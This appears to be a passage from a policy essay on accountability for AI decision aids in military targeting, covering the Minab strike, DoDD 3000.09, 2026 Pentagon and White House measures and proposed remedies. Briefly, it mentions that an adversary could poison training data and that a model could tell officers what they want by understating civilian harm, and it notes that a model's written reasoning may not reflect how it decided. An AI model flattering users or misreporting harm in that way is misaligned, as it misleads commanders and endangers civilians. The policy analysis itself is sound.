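Commanders have long acted on radar plots and staff reports they couldn't check themselves. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft.

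The analogy holds only as far as the evidence of the two machines' reliability is similar. The Navy has a long record of catapult launches, and everyone on deck sees a failure at once. Most users of a targeting aid have no error rate, and may never learn who was in a house that was hit. If tests have shown that an aid recognises trucks well, its output can support a reasonable belief that a truck is there, but it would be weak support for a belief about who sleeps in a building, especially if the users could have checked with a drone.

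The legal standard could also weaken if most commanders come to accept a machine's proposal in under a minute, because a court that asks what a reasonable commander would do may find that he would do the same. Woodcock and Dorsey warn of this, though they insist that the underlying duties remain. One safeguard would be to judge which checks were feasible by how much time the force could have allowed for them, so that it could not reduce its duty by choosing to move faster.

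### Knowledge that nobody put together

A failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, as Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). To commit one, somebody must wilfully direct an attack at civilians or launch an indiscriminate one. But a gross failure to verify can be evidence that the attacker intended the result or accepted the risk.

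Writing in March from early reports, Bo thought the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to dispute. That judgment seems hasty for a targeter who saw only a wrong label, since a misleading record makes an innocent mistake more likely. Her argument is much stronger against an officer who knew the entries were old and waived the checks.

Bo also argues that choosing the data for an AI platform is a precaution, so feeding it old data could breach the duty to take precautions. This argument usefully extends the duty to people who set up the system long before anyone proposed a target. She says such platforms can already flag old data, but Palantir reportedly added a function for catching inconsistencies only after the strike.

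In the village case, the patrol knew the date, the database owner knew about the backlog and the developer knew that the software tended to match signals to the nearest unit. Together they knew enough to stop the strike. A criminal court can't combine their knowledge and attribute it to the commander. But the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of which member knew what, so it can have broken the law even if none of its officers committed a crime.

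Sharing the work can also weaken the checks. Suppose five people review an assessment that contains a mistake. If they work independently and each has an even chance of catching it, all five miss it about 3% of the time. If each relies on the other four and catches only one mistake in twenty, all five miss it 77% of the time. A sixth reviewer would help very little in the second case.

Secrecy then makes it hard to find out which case applied. Bo points out that classification already hampers inquiries into targeting mistakes, and that AI systems whose workings are hard to trace could hamper them further. The families can't see the target file, and the vendor may treat its test results as confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, but an investigator with a security clearance could read everything and publish who approved the target, what they had seen and how long they took, without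 revealing how the sensors work.

### A directive for weapons, not for advice

The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, data sources that staff can audit, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets, and excludes systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers an image recogniser inside a missile, but not the same recogniser on a headquarters screen, even if an officer there accepts everything it proposes.

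If the Pentagon counted Maven and the missiles it helps aim as one semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply. Senior officials still would not have to review it under the directive, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

The directive partly fills this gap by repeating five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for AI in general. Under these principles, staff remain responsible for how they use AI, and testing continues throughout a system's life. But they set no acceptable error rate for a decision aid.

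The directive doesn't guarantee a human decision either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". A Pentagon official has since said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That claim is about practice, which could change without any change to the directive.

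### The case for extending it

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the directive to cover decision aids. They argue that an aid may not preserve human judgement even if it only advises, because it shapes the choices before the commander sees them. Under their proposal, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would review each AI-generated target at every stage, and lawyers would review the aid as they review a weapon.

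The possible failures they list are the best reason for a new rule. An enemy could corrupt the training data, or a model could produce the answers officers want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments but not in documented military use. A commander would be unlikely to spot them in the output, so someone has to look for them before the system enters service.

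Kahn makes much of the case for relying on existing structures. Armed forces already assign responsibility when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes, and she expects them to do the same for autonomous systems. Through testing, doctrine and training, armed forces also control the users of their systems more closely than most companies can. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, supports her view. According to Bloomberg News, it makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use, and warns against over-reliance on AI.

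Existing law may well be enough to decide whom to blame, but it does less to give commanders the error rates they need beforehand. An attack on the wrong house can also go unnoticed, unlike a ship's grounding. Extending the directive to decision aids would help, but the term is hard to define. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes widespread disagreement over what even an autonomous weapon is. "Decision aid" could cover anything from Maven to a spreadsheet. A reasonable compromise would cover only functions that propose, rank or describe targets, and exclude those such as fuel tracking.

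Naming one accountable person can also be unfair. A captain who must clear 80 targets an hour and can't slow the queue would answer for conditions that someone else created. It would be fairer to name whoever set the pace as well.

### What the Pentagon and Congress did in 2026

US policy in 2026 mostly favoured speed. In a strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the newest models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the strategy's seven main projects is to develop AI agents for decision support, from campaign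 planning to strikes.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls the Pentagon's strategy the third of its kind in four years. The strategy's measures of success are speed, usage and effect on the mission. An aid that officers use constantly and trust too much could score well on speed and usage.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum also calls for testing and standard evaluation methods. It holds commanders accountable, but in a sentence about Americans' civil liberties, not about foreign civilians. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared, and a report on a 16 September hearing still treated the 2023 text as current.

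That hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that can question witnesses but can't pass laws. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that the person pressing the button often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to ask how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. The testimony was informed opinion and didn't measure how often people approve recommendations without real control.

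MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a September Pentagon instruction that treats AI-written code as unverified input. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve any change that affects safety. A similar rule for AI-generated targets would settle much of the argument about reasonable belief.

The other rule speeds up defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Speed makes sense when drones are approaching, but officials have a reason to approve requests if only refusals require a signed explanation.

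Congress may add further requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill that would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, independent testing, and a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

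Japan's defence ministry addressed decision aids more directly in its first basic policy on AI, issued in July 2024. The ministry expects AI to help commanders decide, acknowledges the risk of errors and bias, and requires human involvement because AI's role is to assist human judgement. The policy therefore covers software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the Pentagon also promises human involvement, and the witnesses in Washington doubted that it was enough. The policy contains little about advice to political leaders on whether to go to war, which was the purpose of the KGB's model.

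### What the remedies would fix and cost

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Nobody can establish who saw what | Storage, and a record that an enemy could steal | Why a person agreed |
| Source trails | An old or repeated report looks like new evidence | Linking old databases; protecting informants | A false report with a clear origin |
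| Independent testing | Developers and users don't know the error rate | Delay, and a repeat after each update | Situations the testers didn't foresee |
| Limits on each reviewer's caseload | Approval becomes automatic | More staff or fewer strikes | Errors that no image reveals |
| Incident reporting | Only disasters lead to lessons | Staff time, and protection for people who report | Errors that nobody notices |
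| Use restrictions | People rely on a system for tasks it does badly | Lost capability, perhaps in an emergency | Bad data in permitted uses |

Logs are probably the cheapest of these, and they would help most with the eight excuses, since they could show whether the analyst opened the old report. They need to record what was on the screen as well as who clicked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to keep the model's written reasoning, which is worth having, though investigators shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

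A limit on caseloads would require many more staff. At 80 targets an hour, two people could review 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. At six an hour, reviewing the same list would take 17 people, or 34 if a second reviewer had to judge each target without seeing the first reviewer's answer. A force that can't spare them would have to strike fewer targets, which commanders would resist most on the first day of a war.

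The Senate's draft would assign independent testing to DOT&E, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it unable to do the tests the law would require. An incident repository would complement those tests by collecting near misses from real operations, provided officers can report their own mistakes without ending their careers.

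Vendors have also tried to restrict how armed forces use their models. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any lawful use. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it sued. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNet's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The limits Anthropic wanted would not have covered the village strike, in which a person approved the target.

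The government objects that a supplier could withdraw software in the middle of an operation, and NSPM-11 calls for contracts that prevent this. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit government use, so vendors now have less reason to set such limits. The Pentagon could instead write its own restriction, such as a rule that no building goes on a target list based only on a machine's label. The Barrier Removal Board could waive that rule unless Congress put it into law.
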